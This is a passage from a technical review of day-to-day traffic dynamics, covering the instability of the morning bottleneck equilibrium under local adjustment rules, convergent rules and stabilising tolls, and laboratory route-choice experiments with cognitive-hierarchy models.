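A rule is pressure-related if each traveller picks a departure time that would cost them no more than their present one, provided the queue stayed the same. Best replies and many other myopic rules are pressure-related. A pressure-related rule is local if the direction in which a traveller moves depends only on the slope of their cost at their own arrival time. A traveller whose cost was rising then leaves earlier the next day, and one whose cost was falling leaves later. Travellers need to know only how the queue was changing when they arrived. A local rule is order-preserving if travellers leave in the same order every day.

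Both restrictions should favour stability. Under a local rule, only travellers inside a disturbance react to it, whereas other rules can cause travellers throughout the rush to adjust. The equilibrium has a unique order, so preserving that order removes one way for the system to move away from equilibrium.

Fixing the order has an odd consequence. The bottleneck works at full capacity from 7:25 to 9:25, so travellers who always leave in the same order always arrive at the same times. A traveller who leaves home five minutes earlier gets to work no earlier and waits five minutes longer. Under these rules, then, the wait Q(t) of the traveller who arrives at time t moves in the direction of that traveller's cost slope:

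[tomorrow's Q(t) − today's Q(t)] × (slope of the traveller's cost at t) ≥ 0.

The proof uses no other information about behaviour. Some travellers may react strongly and others hardly at all.

### The largest deviation cannot shrink

Let Q\*(t) be the equilibrium wait and e(t) = Q(t) − Q\*(t) the deviation from it. The cost slope of an early traveller who arrives at t is Q′(t) − β(n(t)), where n(t) is that traveller's number. At equilibrium this slope is zero, so Q\*′(t) = β(n(t)). Subtracting gives

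slope of the traveller's cost at t = e′(t).

The same is true of late travellers. So the slope of the deviation determines which way travellers move, and its size does not matter.

Suppose that in the example, travellers who arrive between 8:00 and 8:40 wait longer than at equilibrium, and that the extra wait rises smoothly to three minutes at 8:20 and then falls smoothly. Each traveller shifts their departure by five minutes times the slope of their cost. The table shows what happens in one day, in minutes.

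| Arrives | Excess wait today | Change in departure | Excess wait tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:05 | 0.4 | 0.8 earlier | 1.3 |
| 8:10 | 1.5 | 1.2 earlier | 2.7 |
| 8:15 | 2.6 | 0.8 earlier | 3.4 |
| 8:20 | 3.0 | none | 3.0 |
| 8:25 | 2.6 | 0.8 later | 1.7 |
| 8:30 | 1.5 | 1.2 later | 0.3 |
| 8:35 | 0.4 | 0.8 later | −0.4 |

The traveller who arrives at 8:10 leaves 1.2 minutes earlier. If the queue had stayed the same, this traveller would have arrived 2.7 minutes earlier and saved about 0.6 minutes overall. But the people ahead have also left earlier, so the traveller still arrives at 8:10 and waits 1.2 minutes longer. At 8:20, where the excess is largest, its slope is zero, so the traveller arriving then has no local reason to move.

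For the general proof, let m be the largest size of the deviation in either direction, and let t\* be the first time the deviation reaches that size. Suppose the queue at t\* is too long, so e(t\*) = m.

Before t\*, the deviation is smaller than m, so e must have a positive slope at times before t\* that are arbitrarily close to it. At those times, tomorrow's wait is at least as long as today's. Since the wait varies continuously with arrival time, the same holds at t\*, so tomorrow's deviation there is still at least m. If the queue at t\* is too short, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

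So the largest deviation never shrinks from one day to the next. Even an arbitrarily small disturbance, such as a low, smooth bump added to the equilibrium queue, never dies out. The argument also holds for large disturbances, so under these rules a state with the right order and the right rush period never converges to equilibrium unless it starts there.

### How strong the result is

Bar-Gera and colleagues call an equilibrium stable with respect to a class of rules if at least one rule in the class converges to it from every nearby state. Most stability results concern a single rule, so proving that it fails leaves open the possibility that another would succeed. Here no rule in the class succeeds, not even one designed for a particular disturbance.

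Changing the rule from day to day does not help either, because the argument applies to each day separately. In the two-route game with a fixed learning rate, sufficiently small steps restore convergence, but here travellers who react more cautiously prolong the deviation without removing it.

The theorem holds however small the differences between travellers are, but it does not automatically cover identical travellers. We could renumber identical travellers every day in their order of arrival, and the proof would apply to any rule that then met the condition on the queue, but many plausible rules do not meet it.

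The theorem rules out convergence but does not prove that disturbances grow, so "unstable" is weaker here than it sounds. For example, a rule under which nobody ever changes departure time meets all three conditions, because the left-hand side of the inequality is then zero, yet it leaves every disturbance unchanged. For identical commuters under replicator dynamics, Iryo proved the stronger result that some disturbances leave the neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

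### Where the deviation goes

Bar-Gera and colleagues also describe a version with continuous days, in which the wait at arrival time t changes at a rate a(t) times the cost slope. Since that slope equals e′(t), the deviation follows

∂e/∂(day) = a(t) × ∂e/∂t.

This is a transport equation, so the deviation moves but its peak height stays the same. If a is constant, the whole deviation moves toward earlier arrival times at a speed of a minutes per day. If a varies over the rush, the deviation also stretches or narrows as it moves.

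The table shows the beginning of this movement. Travellers on the rising side of the bump lengthen the queue there, and those on the falling side shorten it, so the bump moves earlier. After one day its peak is at about 8:16 instead of 8:20. But the peak has also grown from 3.0 minutes to 3.4, which the transport equation does not predict. The growth comes from the daily jumps. Suppose the deviation is a regular ripple with a period of P minutes, and travellers shift their departure by a minutes times the slope. One day's adjustment multiplies the height of the ripple by

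√(1 + (2πa/P)²).

This is always above 1. A ripple with a period of 40 minutes grows in height by 27% a day if a is five minutes and by 1.2% a day if a is one minute. Shorter ripples grow faster. The growth cannot continue forever, because the queue cannot become negative or lengthen faster than time passes. The example rule that Bar-Gera and colleagues give therefore includes corrections that keep the wait positive and switch off the response near kinks in the queue.

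In the continuous version, a bump that keeps sliding earlier eventually reaches the start of the rush. At five minutes a day, the peak would move from 8:20 to 7:25 in 11 days. Under the equation alone, the bump would then leave the rush entirely and the queue would be at equilibrium. This cannot happen, because the first traveller would have to wait with nobody ahead. The model keeps the wait at zero at both ends of the rush, so the rule must slow the bump down, and the bump's front edge steepens as it is squeezed against the start.

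Long-run behaviour is an open question even in simpler settings with continuous days. Bressan, Liu and colleagues, in *Variational Analysis of Nash Equilibria for a Model of Traffic Flow*, simulated identical drivers on a highway where cars slow down as traffic gets denser. The equilibrium appeared unstable, and traffic seemed to approach a chaotic attractor, a set of states among which it wanders irregularly. Bressan, Harmon and Marconi (2026), in *On the Nash Equilibrium for a Model of Traffic Flow*, proved that an adjustment equation of this kind has exactly one solution for all future days. This gives the simulations a firmer basis but does not settle whether the solution approaches the equilibrium.

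### Does the choice of distance matter?

The proof measures the distance from equilibrium by the largest deviation at any time of day. This could make the result misleading, because a deviation that kept its height but narrowed every day would eventually affect almost nobody, and most people would say that traffic had converged.

A limit on how fast queues can grow rules this out. Commuters pass the bottleneck in order of departure, so the wait can rise by at most one minute per minute of arrival time. The equilibrium wait falls by at most Γ minutes per minute, where Γ is the largest late penalty among those who arrive late, so the deviation cannot rise faster than K = 1 + Γ.

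Suppose the queue is m minutes too long at t\*. Then x minutes before t\*, the deviation is still above m − Kx. The graph of the deviation therefore contains a triangle of height m and base m/K, whose area is m²/(2K). If the queue is m minutes too short at t\*, a triangle of the same size lies after t\*. The average deviation over a rush of length T is therefore at least

m²/(2KT).

Since m never shrinks, the average cannot go to zero either. The result also holds when distance is measured in departure times, because arrival times are fixed and a traveller who waits three minutes more than at equilibrium also leaves three minutes earlier.

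However, the bound is small. In the example, K is about 2.6. A three-minute excess wait among early arrivals takes at least three minutes to build up, during which 15 travellers arrive. The theorem is consistent with a state in which these 15 travellers wait up to three minutes too long and the other 585 are exactly at equilibrium. The average excess wait over the whole rush would then be about two seconds, which for a forecaster would be as good as equilibrium. The theorem does not establish whether any rule in the class leads to such a state.

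### Travellers who look further or change places

The proof relies on the restrictions that define the class, and it is worth asking what each of them excludes.

In the disturbance above, the traveller who arrives at 8:20 has no incentive to make a small change in arrival time, but could save about 1.8 minutes by arriving 17 minutes earlier or later, outside the worst of the excess. Under a rule that compares distant times, such as Smith dynamics, this traveller would move. The theorem therefore does not cover Smith dynamics. Nor does it contradict the simulations by Lamotte and Geroliminis, in which travellers could switch to any better time, could overtake one another, and differed in their preferred arrival times instead of their penalties.

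Bar-Gera and colleagues argue that rules without these restrictions are likely to be even less stable, since they cause more people to move and can break the equilibrium order. This is reasonable but unproved. A move across the rush can disturb many other travellers, but it also lets a traveller respond to the size of the deviation, which no traveller does under a local, order-preserving rule.

Local adjustment alone does not prevent convergence. In *Stable local dynamics for day-to-day departure time choice*, Jin (2021) proved that the equilibrium is stable when drivers move only to neighbouring departure times with lower costs. The drivers in his model are identical, and the 2026 theorem does not cover his adjustment rule.

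### A rush that always starts at the same time

The class also requires the rush to begin and end at the same times as at equilibrium. Bar-Gera and colleagues justify this by arguing that the first and last travellers have no reason to move because they meet no queue. This holds for a disturbance in the middle of the rush, but not for every disturbance. Suppose the queue just before 9:25 is shorter than at equilibrium. The last traveller, who is 25 minutes late, could then leave a little earlier and reduce their lateness by enough to outweigh the extra wait. Similarly, the first traveller would gain by leaving later if the queue built up more slowly than at equilibrium.

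Keeping the window fixed is therefore an additional assumption, and it matters because the bump piles up against the start of the rush. A rule that let the start move would also have to bring it back to 7:25, and Satsukawa and colleagues noted that the usual rules fail to do this for identical commuters. Relaxing the assumption may therefore not help, but the theorem does not settle whether it would.

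### Travellers who differ in more than one way

If travellers dislike being late as well as being early, one number is no longer enough to describe each of them. Lindsey (2004), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Trip Cost Function Properties of User Equilibrium*, gave conditions under which a unique equilibrium still exists when groups of drivers differ in their value of travel time, preferred arrival time and schedule costs.

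Bar-Gera and colleagues take a first step toward studying stability in such populations by working backwards from the queue in their example. They ask which other travellers would choose the same arrival times if they faced the same queue. Traveller 300, who has an early penalty of 0.46 and a late penalty of 2.10, arrives at 8:25. That would still be the best time with any late penalty above about 1.2. Below that, the traveller would do better to arrive about 25 minutes late. Many populations in which one penalty does not always fall as the other rises therefore have the same equilibrium queue.

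A traveller whose penalty is close to the critical value is nearly indifferent between arriving early and arriving late, so a small disturbance could move that person from one side of 9:00 to the other. No local rule allows such a jump. Bar-Gera and colleagues expect instability to persist if most travellers' penalties are close to the critical value and their adjustments are still mainly local. They leave the general case open.

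## Adjustment rules and controls that reach the departure-time equilibrium

Each proof that the morning equilibrium is unstable covers only some adjustment rules, so others might still converge. Jin (2020) made this point in *Stable Day-to-Day Dynamics for Departure Time Choice* and looked for a rule that converges. He observed that congestion on a given weekday looks much the same from week to week and that most commuters leave home at fairly fixed times, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which traffic never settles. He found two such rules, and other researchers have added more. The rules differ in how much knowledge and restraint they would require of commuters.

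### Choosing when to arrive before choosing when to leave

In Jin's 2020 rule, commuters first choose when to reach work and then when to leave home. They compare schedule costs instead of total costs, and they move only to arrival times at which the bottleneck has spare capacity. There is no queue at those times, so the schedule cost is the total cost. A commuter who moves to such a time with a lower schedule cost therefore lowers their total cost as well.

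Jin sorts arrival times by schedule cost instead of by the clock. On the bridge with 6,000 commuters, a schedule cost of c minutes belongs to two arrival times, 2c minutes before 9:00 and c/2 minutes after it. The bridge carries 50 cars a minute, so each minute of schedule cost has room for

50 × (2 + ½) = 125 commuters.

In Jin's model, some commuters move each day to a slightly lower schedule cost if there is room. Jin treats them as cars on a one-way road that ends in a wall at a schedule cost of zero, and describes their movement with the Lighthill–Whitham–Richards model, a standard model of road traffic. The cars stop moving when the last 48 minutes of the road are full (6,000/125 = 48), and 48 minutes is also the cost of a trip at the user equilibrium.

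Jin (2018) proved in *On the global stability of departure time user equilibrium* that this rule converges from every starting state. His Lyapunov function is the total schedule cost of all commuters. Each move lowers this total. On the bridge, commuters keep moving until the 48 minutes with the lowest schedule cost are full, when the total reaches its minimum of 144,000 minutes, or 24 minutes per commuter.

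Total schedule cost does not include time spent in the queue, so it can serve as a Lyapunov function only because Jin removes the queue from the adjustment. Once commuters have their arrival times, they set their departure times so that those who arrive closer to 9:00 wait longer and total costs balance. This balancing applies only to the fully used period around 9:00, and Jin assumes no queue at other times.

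It is hard to believe that drivers would behave as this second step requires. A driver who plans to arrive at 9:00 has no reason to leave 48 minutes early unless the queue is already there, but under the rule all drivers create that queue together. The rule also requires early and late arrival times with the same schedule cost to attract equal numbers of commuters. In his 2021 paper, Jin himself criticised earlier work because, among other things, its stable rules assume complete information and decisions on both arrival and departure times.

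Jin also simulated 3,600 vehicles that start from a very uneven pattern and reach equilibrium on day 40. This takes 40 days because Jin assumes that commuters can lower their schedule cost by at most $1 a day, and schedule costs at equilibrium range from zero to $40.

### Moving only to neighbouring departure times

Jin's 2021 rule requires much less of drivers. They compare the total cost of their departure time with the costs of leaving slightly earlier and slightly later, and some move toward the lower cost. All departure times adjust at once, and nobody plans an arrival time.

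To see what these drivers react to, let r be the number of cars that leave per minute and r\* the equilibrium rate for that part of the rush. While there is a queue, each extra minute of delay in leaving changes the cost of the trip by

r/r\* − 1 minutes.

On the bridge, r\* is 100 cars a minute for early commuters. If 110 cars a minute leave around 7:50, each minute a driver delays leaving adds 0.1 minutes to the cost, so drivers shift earlier. If only 90 leave, they shift later. They don't need to know r\*, because the cost slope reflects it.

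Jin proved stability for symmetrical coefficients for moving earlier and later, but gives only numerical examples for asymmetrical ones. The proof also covers only a limited set of starting states. According to Satsukawa and colleagues, the rule confines drivers' choices to times within the equilibrium rush and requires some drivers to be leaving at every moment of it. On the bridge, the theorem would therefore assume that the rush runs from 7:24 to 9:24 and show only how traffic comes to be distributed between those times.

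### Cars that settle one at a time

A 2024 paper by Satsukawa and colleagues models individual cars and examines how drivers' adjustments determine when the rush starts. One driver at a time reconsiders, using today's costs to forecast the cost of a new departure time. If nobody left at that time, the driver interpolates between the costs of the cars that left before and after it. Satsukawa and colleagues prove that from any initial departure pattern, some sequence of moves leads to the approximate equilibrium, with each move lowering the forecast cost of the driver who makes it.

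Their numerical example has 101 cars, a bottleneck that passes one car per minute, and the same penalties as the bridge. If everyone wants to arrive at time 0, the first car leaves at −80 in equilibrium and has a cost of 40. The second leaves at −79.5, waits half a minute and arrives 79 minutes early, so its cost is also 40. The remaining cars have the same cost, and the last leaves at +20.

The sequence of moves first brings the first car to −80, then puts the second car in its place, then the third. A car never delays those ahead of it, so once the first ten cars are in place, the other 91 cannot disturb them, provided that drivers observe two restrictions:

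- Drivers who have settled must stay where they are. Later departure times may be cheaper for a while, because traffic there has not settled yet, and these drivers must pass up the gain.
- Drivers who have not settled must not leave ahead of those who have. If a car cuts in between the first two, the second arrives a minute later, and its driver, whose cost rises to 40.5, is no longer settled.

Without these restrictions, drivers who keep moving to randomly chosen better departure times still reach equilibrium with probability one, but only because they eventually make the right sequence of moves by chance. Satsukawa and colleagues expect this to be rare.

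They also propose a rule that finds the first car's equilibrium departure time. The other drivers try, one after another, to match the first driver's cost. If the first car leaves too late, those who fail to match it end up with higher costs, and if it leaves too early, they end up with lower costs or the last driver still meets a queue. Each failure narrows the range in which the first car's time must lie, and the process starts again. The rule converges from every starting pattern, but slowly. In the simulation, the range narrowed only after 10,000 moves without further progress, which would take about 27 years at one move a day.

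Satsukawa and colleagues acknowledge that the search for the first car's time uses information about the whole rush, as a central controller would. They suggest that gradual individual moves might achieve the same result and leave more natural rules to future work.

The analysis suggests that Smith and replicator dynamics fail because they let any driver overtake any other and do not fix when the rush begins. Jin's 2021 rule assumes fixed start and end times for the rush and prevents long jumps. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A fixed rush and local moves are not enough in general to ensure convergence, because Bar-Gera and colleagues defined a class of order-preserving rules for travellers with different penalties that has both features, and no rule in it converges.

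### Computing the equilibrium

Vickrey's basic model has an exact formula for its equilibrium, but planners also need departure times in larger models that have no such formula. A numerical method for these models need not imitate commuters. Daly and Bar-Gera (2021), in *Exploration of maximum-to-minimum shifts in generic methods for departure time choice models*, tried a simple method that in each iteration moves some travellers from the departure interval with the highest cost to the one with the lowest.

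In their numerical tests on the basic model, when they shifted the same number every time, the result settled at a distance from equilibrium proportional to that number. Smaller shifts are therefore more accurate but take more iterations. The tests also suggest, without a general proof, that adapting the shift size along the way can reach any desired accuracy.

Guo and colleagues prove convergence for a two-stage method that covers departure times and a choice among parallel routes. The inner stage separates commuters who arrive early from those who arrive late. It equalizes costs within the early group and then within the late group, using swaps like those in Smith's rule. The outer stage moves some commuters from the higher-cost group to the other, and the inner stage runs again.

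For the bridge, suppose 4,000 commuters arrive early and 2,000 late. After the inner stage, each early commuter has a cost of 0.5 × 4,000/50 = 40 minutes and each late commuter 2 × 2,000/50 = 80 minutes. The outer stage therefore moves commuters to the early group. The gap between the two costs shrinks with every round until 4,800 arrive early, 1,200 arrive late, and everyone's cost is 48 minutes.

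The separation works because the cost of delay jumps only at 9:00 and is therefore the same for everybody within a group. Late commuters cannot delay the early ones because they leave after them. The method uses the order of departure, as Satsukawa and colleagues do, but with two groups instead of individual cars.

The methods that reliably compute the departure-time equilibrium are poor descriptions of drivers, so their success doesn't suggest that commuters would find it. In the two-stage method, nobody may cross from one side of 9:00 to the other until both sides have settled. In the method of Daly and Bar-Gera, only travellers in the worst interval may move, however much others could gain by moving. Commuters have no reason to follow such rules, though a computer can enforce them.

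### Commuters who choose imprecisely

Traffic can also settle because commuters don't respond precisely to costs. It then settles somewhere other than the user equilibrium, as it does when drivers forget part of their experience in route choice. Under the logit formula with a noise level of η minutes, the cost slope that Jin's drivers follow gives an equation for the departure rate at rest, while there is a queue:

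dr/dt = (r/η) × (1 − r/r\*).

At the user equilibrium, the departure rate on the bridge drops abruptly at 8:12. Under logit choice it changes continuously, approaching each equilibrium rate over roughly η minutes. Some commuters also leave before the queue forms or after it has cleared. Solving the equation for the whole rush gives a longest wait of about 48 − 1.7η minutes, for η up to about ten. With η = 10, about 1,000 commuters cross before the queue begins at 7:46, and nobody waits longer than 31 minutes.

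In the same example, if commuters adjust by logit dynamics in continuous days, small perturbations of this state die out only when the noise parameter η is above roughly seven minutes. At that level, commuters are 2.7 times as likely to choose a departure time that is seven minutes better than another. The longest wait is then about 36 minutes, a quarter less than at the user equilibrium. With much less noise, the rest state would be closer to the user equilibrium, but traffic would move away from that rest state.

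Under bounded rationality, commuters ignore savings below some threshold, so traffic can settle in any state in which nobody could save more than that. With a threshold of ten minutes, the longest wait at the bridge could be 38 minutes in one such state and 58 in another. A forecast of that wait based on the user equilibrium could therefore be ten minutes too high or too low, even after traffic has settled.

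*Day-to-day departure time choice under bounded rationality in the bottleneck model* adapts Smith's rule and a similar one to boundedly rational commuters, and reports that traffic may fail to converge even to their wider set of rest states. The study also proposes a toll that changes from day to day as traffic adjusts. Satsukawa and colleagues report that suitable pricing of this kind makes traffic converge to the system optimum, the state with the lowest total cost, instead of an equilibrium.

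### A toll that vanishes at equilibrium

A planner may want to stabilize the existing equilibrium without changing it. Iryo, Smith and Watling (2020), in *Stabilisation strategy for unstable transport systems under general evolutionary dynamics*, designed a toll for this purpose. The authority picks a target traffic level for each route or departure slot and charges

toll = α × (actual traffic − target traffic),

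where α is a positive constant. Users of a slot with less traffic than its target receive a discount. If the target is the equilibrium, nobody pays anything once traffic gets there.

The toll works by making costs monotone. The three-slot bottleneck with a spillover ratio of 2.5 is a convenient example. When the shares of the two groups change by a and b, the sum in the definition of monotone costs is −0.5(a² − ab + b²), which is negative. The traffic in the three slots changes by a, b − a and −b, so the toll adds

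α × [a² + (b − a)² + b²] = 2α × (a² − ab + b²).

The total is positive if α is above 0.25. Smith dynamics then converge from every starting state to the even split, which they previously moved away from. The necessary charges are small. With α = 0.3, if a tenth of group A moves from slot 2 to slot 1, users of slot 1 pay 0.03 and users of slot 2 get a discount of 0.03, compared with an equilibrium delay of 2.25 in slot 2.

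Iryo and colleagues give an example with three routes where each user adds a cost of 2 to their own route, 4 to one of the other routes and 1 to the third. The only equilibrium has equal traffic on all three and is unstable under Smith dynamics, but any α above 0.5 stabilizes it. They prove that a large enough α makes costs monotone in the same sense in a very general class of transport systems, including those with several equilibria. An authority could therefore use the toll to select an equilibrium it prefers, even one that would repel traffic without the toll.

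### What the authority has to know

To set the toll, the authority has to count the traffic on each route or in each time slot, but it does not need to know who the travellers are, when they want to arrive or how they weigh delay against lateness. Two other quantities are harder to obtain.

The value of α that guarantees stability depends on how steeply costs respond to traffic, which the authority usually doesn't know. Iryo and colleagues suggest starting with a small α and raising it until traffic settles.

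The other is the target, since the authority cannot observe an equilibrium that traffic never reaches. It can use average traffic over some period as the first target, apply the toll, wait for traffic to settle, and use the resulting traffic as the next target. Iryo and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the tolls people pay once traffic has settled are at most proportional to the error in the target. They also prove an upper bound on these tolls that does not depend on α. They do not prove that repeated updates bring the target to the equilibrium.

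The procedure was tested on departure times at a single bottleneck, with five groups of travellers who differed in their preferred times, penalties and values of time. Without a toll, traffic did not settle. In the main example, α = 10 was too small to stop the fluctuations. With α = 100 traffic settled, and after 15 updates the tolls and discounts together came to less than 5% of total travel cost. Traffic also settled with α = 1,000, but the tolls were higher and did not fall as the target changed.

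The toll with α = 100 also stabilized traffic in 100 randomly generated cases, but in several of them the tolls did not shrink as the authority updated the target. Reducing α to 20 solved this problem in one of the worst cases.

Travellers adjusted continuously in most of these tests, so Iryo and colleagues also ran two cases with daily steps, in which 5% of travellers reconsidered each day. The toll started on day 40 and the target changed every 40 days. After 500 days, traffic no longer changed from day to day, and tolls and discounts amounted to about 2–3% of travel costs.

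During those 500 days, travellers would face charges that depend on other travellers' choices that morning, and some might pay much more than they expected. Iryo and colleagues suggest announcing the toll in advance. Travellers would then react to the announcement as well as to their past trips, which the model does not include. The researchers also know of no measurements of how much of the day-to-day variation in travel times comes from instability, so the benefit of removing the instability is uncertain.

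## Laboratory experiments with repeated travel choices

Traffic on a real road changes from day to day because of weather, accidents and shifting demand, as well as drivers' own adjustments. Laboratory experiments can isolate these adjustments. Subjects repeatedly choose a route or a departure time and see their travel cost after each choice, while the number of travellers and the cost formulas stay the same. The experimenter also knows the equilibrium exactly and can measure how far subjects' choices are from it.

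### Eighteen drivers on two roads

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran 12 sessions with 18 students each. In each of 200 rounds, every student chose between a main road and a side road, with travel times of

main road: 6 + 2 × (number of users)

side road: 12 + 3 × (number of users).

With 12 students on the main road and six on the side road, both roads take 30 units of time, and anyone who switched would need 32 or 33. Every pure equilibrium has this split, although any six students could be on the side road. In each round, a student earned 40 points minus the travel time, and each point was worth 1.5 pfennigs. Students learned the time on the road they had taken, and in half of the sessions they also learned the time on the other road.

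The average number of students on the side road almost exactly matched the equilibrium, at 5.98 with feedback on one road and 6.06 with feedback on both. But the number kept varying until the end of every session, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94. Feedback on both roads reduced the average standard deviation just from 1.78 to 1.67. Variation of this size adds only about 0.8 to an average travel time of 30.

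Students also kept changing roads. On average, about 4.8 of the 18 students changed roads per round with feedback on one road, and 4.3 with feedback on both. Some students with feedback on one road may have switched just to find out how long the other road took. With feedback on both, the number of changes tended to fall during each of the six sessions but stayed far from zero. Students who changed roads more often earned less.

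The game also has an equilibrium in which every student independently takes the main road with probability 58/85, or about 68%. If the students had played this equilibrium, the number on the side road would have had a standard deviation of 1.98, higher than in any session, and there would have been 72% more road changes. Selten and colleagues therefore reject it as a description of behaviour. The students' totals were slightly steadier than independent random choices would have made them.

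A standard deviation cannot show whether the variation is a cycle. If the side road carried four and eight students in alternate rounds, the standard deviation would be 2, about the same as if students chose at random. Students would not have to react very strongly to produce such a cycle. With these travel times, students who followed multiplicative weights would overshoot by growing amounts if each extra unit of time cut their odds of choosing a road by more than about 10%.

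Selten and colleagues classified 44% of the students as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad result, and 14% as contrary responders, who tended to leave after a good one because they expected a fast road to attract a crowd. The other 42% showed no clear tendency. Contrary responders partly offset the direct ones' reactions, which should make overshooting less likely. In a later route-choice experiment, *Contrarians do better* (Meneguzzer, 2019) found that subjects who responded contrarily to information did better than others.

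Selten and colleagues also simulated a simple learning model in which each player has four strategies: main road, side road, direct response and contrary response. The probability of using a strategy is proportional to the total payoff it has earned so far, plus a starting value. The researchers tried 12,100 combinations of starting values. With one of them, the simulations fell within the experimental range on all six measures compared, including the size of the fluctuations and the number of road changes. The payoff totals grow with every round, so each new result matters less and learning slows. Choices stay random, however, so the simulated traffic keeps varying.

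### Calm rounds that did not last

Iida, Akiyama and Uchida (1992), in *Experimental analysis of dynamic route choice behavior*, concluded from a shorter experiment that traffic on two parallel routes seems hard to bring to equilibrium. According to Watling (1992), in *The Day-to-Day Dynamics of Route Choice*, 40 participants made 20 hypothetical trips to work under each of two conditions. In the first, they learned the previous day's travel time on their own route. In the second, they saw all the travel times they had experienced and all their earlier forecasts. Traffic was unstable in both conditions, and more so in the first. It appeared to settle after about ten days but then became unstable again.

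*Experimental Analysis Approach to Estimation of Dynamic Route Choice Model* (Iida, Uno and Uchida, 1992) describes a follow-up with 56 participants and 21 rounds, in which the same thing happened. One route was longer but had more capacity, and at equilibrium each route carried half of the traffic. Participants learned only the time on the route they had taken. Traffic stayed close to equilibrium from round 9 to round 14, then oscillated until the end, with too many participants on the longer route. The researchers could not tell whether the oscillation would have died out.

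The oscillation must have come mostly from participants' forecasts rather than from careless choices. Before each choice, participants wrote down the time they expected on each route, and 52 of the 56 chose the route they expected to be faster (or equally fast) in at least 18 of the 21 rounds. The number of route changes varied widely, with 21 participants switching at most three times and 14 at least eight times.

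### Three routes over 26 days

Most experiments run many simulated days in an hour or two. Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018), in *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*, instead asked 268 people, mostly students at a Chinese university, to choose one of three partly overlapping routes once a day for 26 calendar days, using the messaging app WeChat. Each morning, participants saw the previous day's travel times on all three routes. The only user equilibrium has about 89 people on each route and a travel time of 142 minutes. Travel times rise steeply with traffic. By the experiment's formulas, if ten people moved from the middle route to one of the others at equilibrium, the travel times on those two routes would differ by about 78 minutes.

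Participants who chose the day's fastest route received a random reward that averaged one yuan. They therefore earned no more on a route one minute slower than the best than on a route an hour slower. Similarly, in the nine-day cycle of the thirty cars, drivers' urge to switch did not weaken as the gap between routes closed, so we might expect traffic in the experiment to keep shifting back and forth between routes.

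Instead, the swings became smaller. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics*, analysed the same data and reported likelihoods from which the typical deviation from equilibrium, an even split, can be calculated. With the first day as day 0, a route's traffic was typically about 17 people away from equilibrium on days 1–9, ten on days 10–16 and six on days 17–25. If all 268 people had picked routes at random, the typical deviation would have been about eight, so by the end the fluctuations were no larger than chance would produce.

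The experiment by Ye and colleagues is the best laboratory evidence of convergence in route choice, but they stopped it on the 26th day because traffic was close to equilibrium. Traffic could have started to oscillate again later, as it did after six calm rounds in the follow-up experiment by Iida and colleagues.

Ye and colleagues fitted five standard adjustment models to the data, including Smith's route-swapping rule. None of them reproduced the early swings in simulations of the whole period, though they did better at predicting each day from the one before. In all five, the estimated effect of travel times had the expected sign, so participants on balance moved from slower routes to faster ones. With the estimated strength of reaction, Smith's rule would shrink a small deviation from equilibrium by more than half each day without overshooting. The rule therefore predicted the direction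 of adjustment and the equilibrium correctly, but the adjustment it predicted was much smoother than the one observed.

### Drivers who predict other drivers

Shen and colleagues found that on six days in the first two weeks, more people switched to the previous day's second-fastest route than to the fastest. This makes sense for drivers who expect others to rush to the fastest route, but not for myopic drivers. More than a third of the participants interviewed described this kind of reasoning. Iida and his colleagues had also seen signs that some participants allowed for other drivers' switching.

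Shen and colleagues model how travellers adjust from day to day using cognitive hierarchy theory, which sorts people by how many steps ahead they think. Travellers at step 0 assume that tomorrow's traffic will be the same as today's and adjust to today's times. Travellers at step 1 believe that everyone else is at step 0, predict tomorrow's traffic on that basis, and adjust to the predicted times. Travellers at step 2 believe that the others are a mixture of steps 0 and 1. Nobody considers that others might think as far ahead as they do.

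The table compares three versions of the model. A score of 0% means that the model predicts the choices no better than a guess of one third on each route every day, and 100% would require knowing every day's totals in advance. The percentages follow from the likelihoods that Shen and colleagues report.

| Travellers in the model | Days 1–9 | Days 1–16 | Days 1–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 0 only | 8% | 8% | 7% |
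| steps 0 and 1 | 40% | 29% | 26% |
| steps 0, 1 and 2 | 68% | 53% | 42% |

Prediction clearly helps to explain the first nine days. A model with three groups that differed only in how strongly they reacted still missed the swings, so extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. However, the statistical tests overstate the evidence, because they treat thousands of choices by 268 people as independent, and the researchers fitted and judged the models on the same days.

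The model fits poorly after day 16. With all three steps, it seems to do slightly worse over the last nine days than guessing that one third of participants take each route. Shen and colleagues suggest, partly from conversations with participants, that people had given up on predicting and chose at random. This cannot be the whole explanation, because all three totals on day 18 were the same as the day before. If everybody had chosen at random, the chance of this would have been at most about one in 300. Perhaps many participants had stopped switching.

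### Rest points that depend on wrong forecasts

The model of Shen and colleagues can settle away from the user equilibrium. Suppose three of the thirty drivers are at step 0 and 27 are at step 1. If only the three take the direct road, it takes 48 minutes and the bypass takes 50. Suppose also that the 27 expect 1.5 cars to switch for every minute of difference. They then forecast six cars on the direct road the next day and a travel time of 51 minutes, so they stay on the bypass. The three stay on the direct road because it is faster. The same choices repeat each day, and the forecast of six cars is wrong each time.

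The user equilibrium, with five cars on the direct road, is also a rest point. The starting point determines which rest point traffic reaches. In simulations with three parallel routes, traffic from every start reached the user equilibrium when travellers expected weak reactions from others. As the expected reactions grew stronger, first some starts and then all of them led to other rest points. These are not always worse than the user equilibrium. In the thirty-car example, total travel time is 1,494 minutes with three cars on the direct road, compared with 1,500 at the user equilibrium.

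Prediction also changes what happens near the user equilibrium. On two routes, let u be the number of extra cars on route 1, and let s be the number of minutes by which the time gap changes for each car that moves. Travellers react with strength γ, and those at step 1 believe that others react with strength γ̂. With step 0 only, tomorrow's excess is

(1 − γs/2) u.

With steps 0 and 1, it is

(1 − γs + γγ̂s²/4) u.

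If the forecasts are accurate, γ̂ equals γ and the second factor becomes (1 − γs/2)². In both cases, the equilibrium is stable when γs is below 4, so thinking ahead does not change the threshold. Above the threshold, traffic made up of step-0 drivers swings from one side of the equilibrium to the other. Traffic that includes forecasters drifts off to one side, because a square is never negative, and can settle at another rest point.

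Inaccurate forecasts shift the stability threshold. The equilibrium is stable over a smaller range if travellers overestimate how strongly others react, and over a larger range if they underestimate it slightly.

At these rest points, drivers would have to keep making forecasts that prove wrong every day. The 27 drivers could learn within a week that the rush to the direct road never comes, but the model does not include this learning. It may therefore describe the early days of adjustment, where it also fits the data best, better than the long run.

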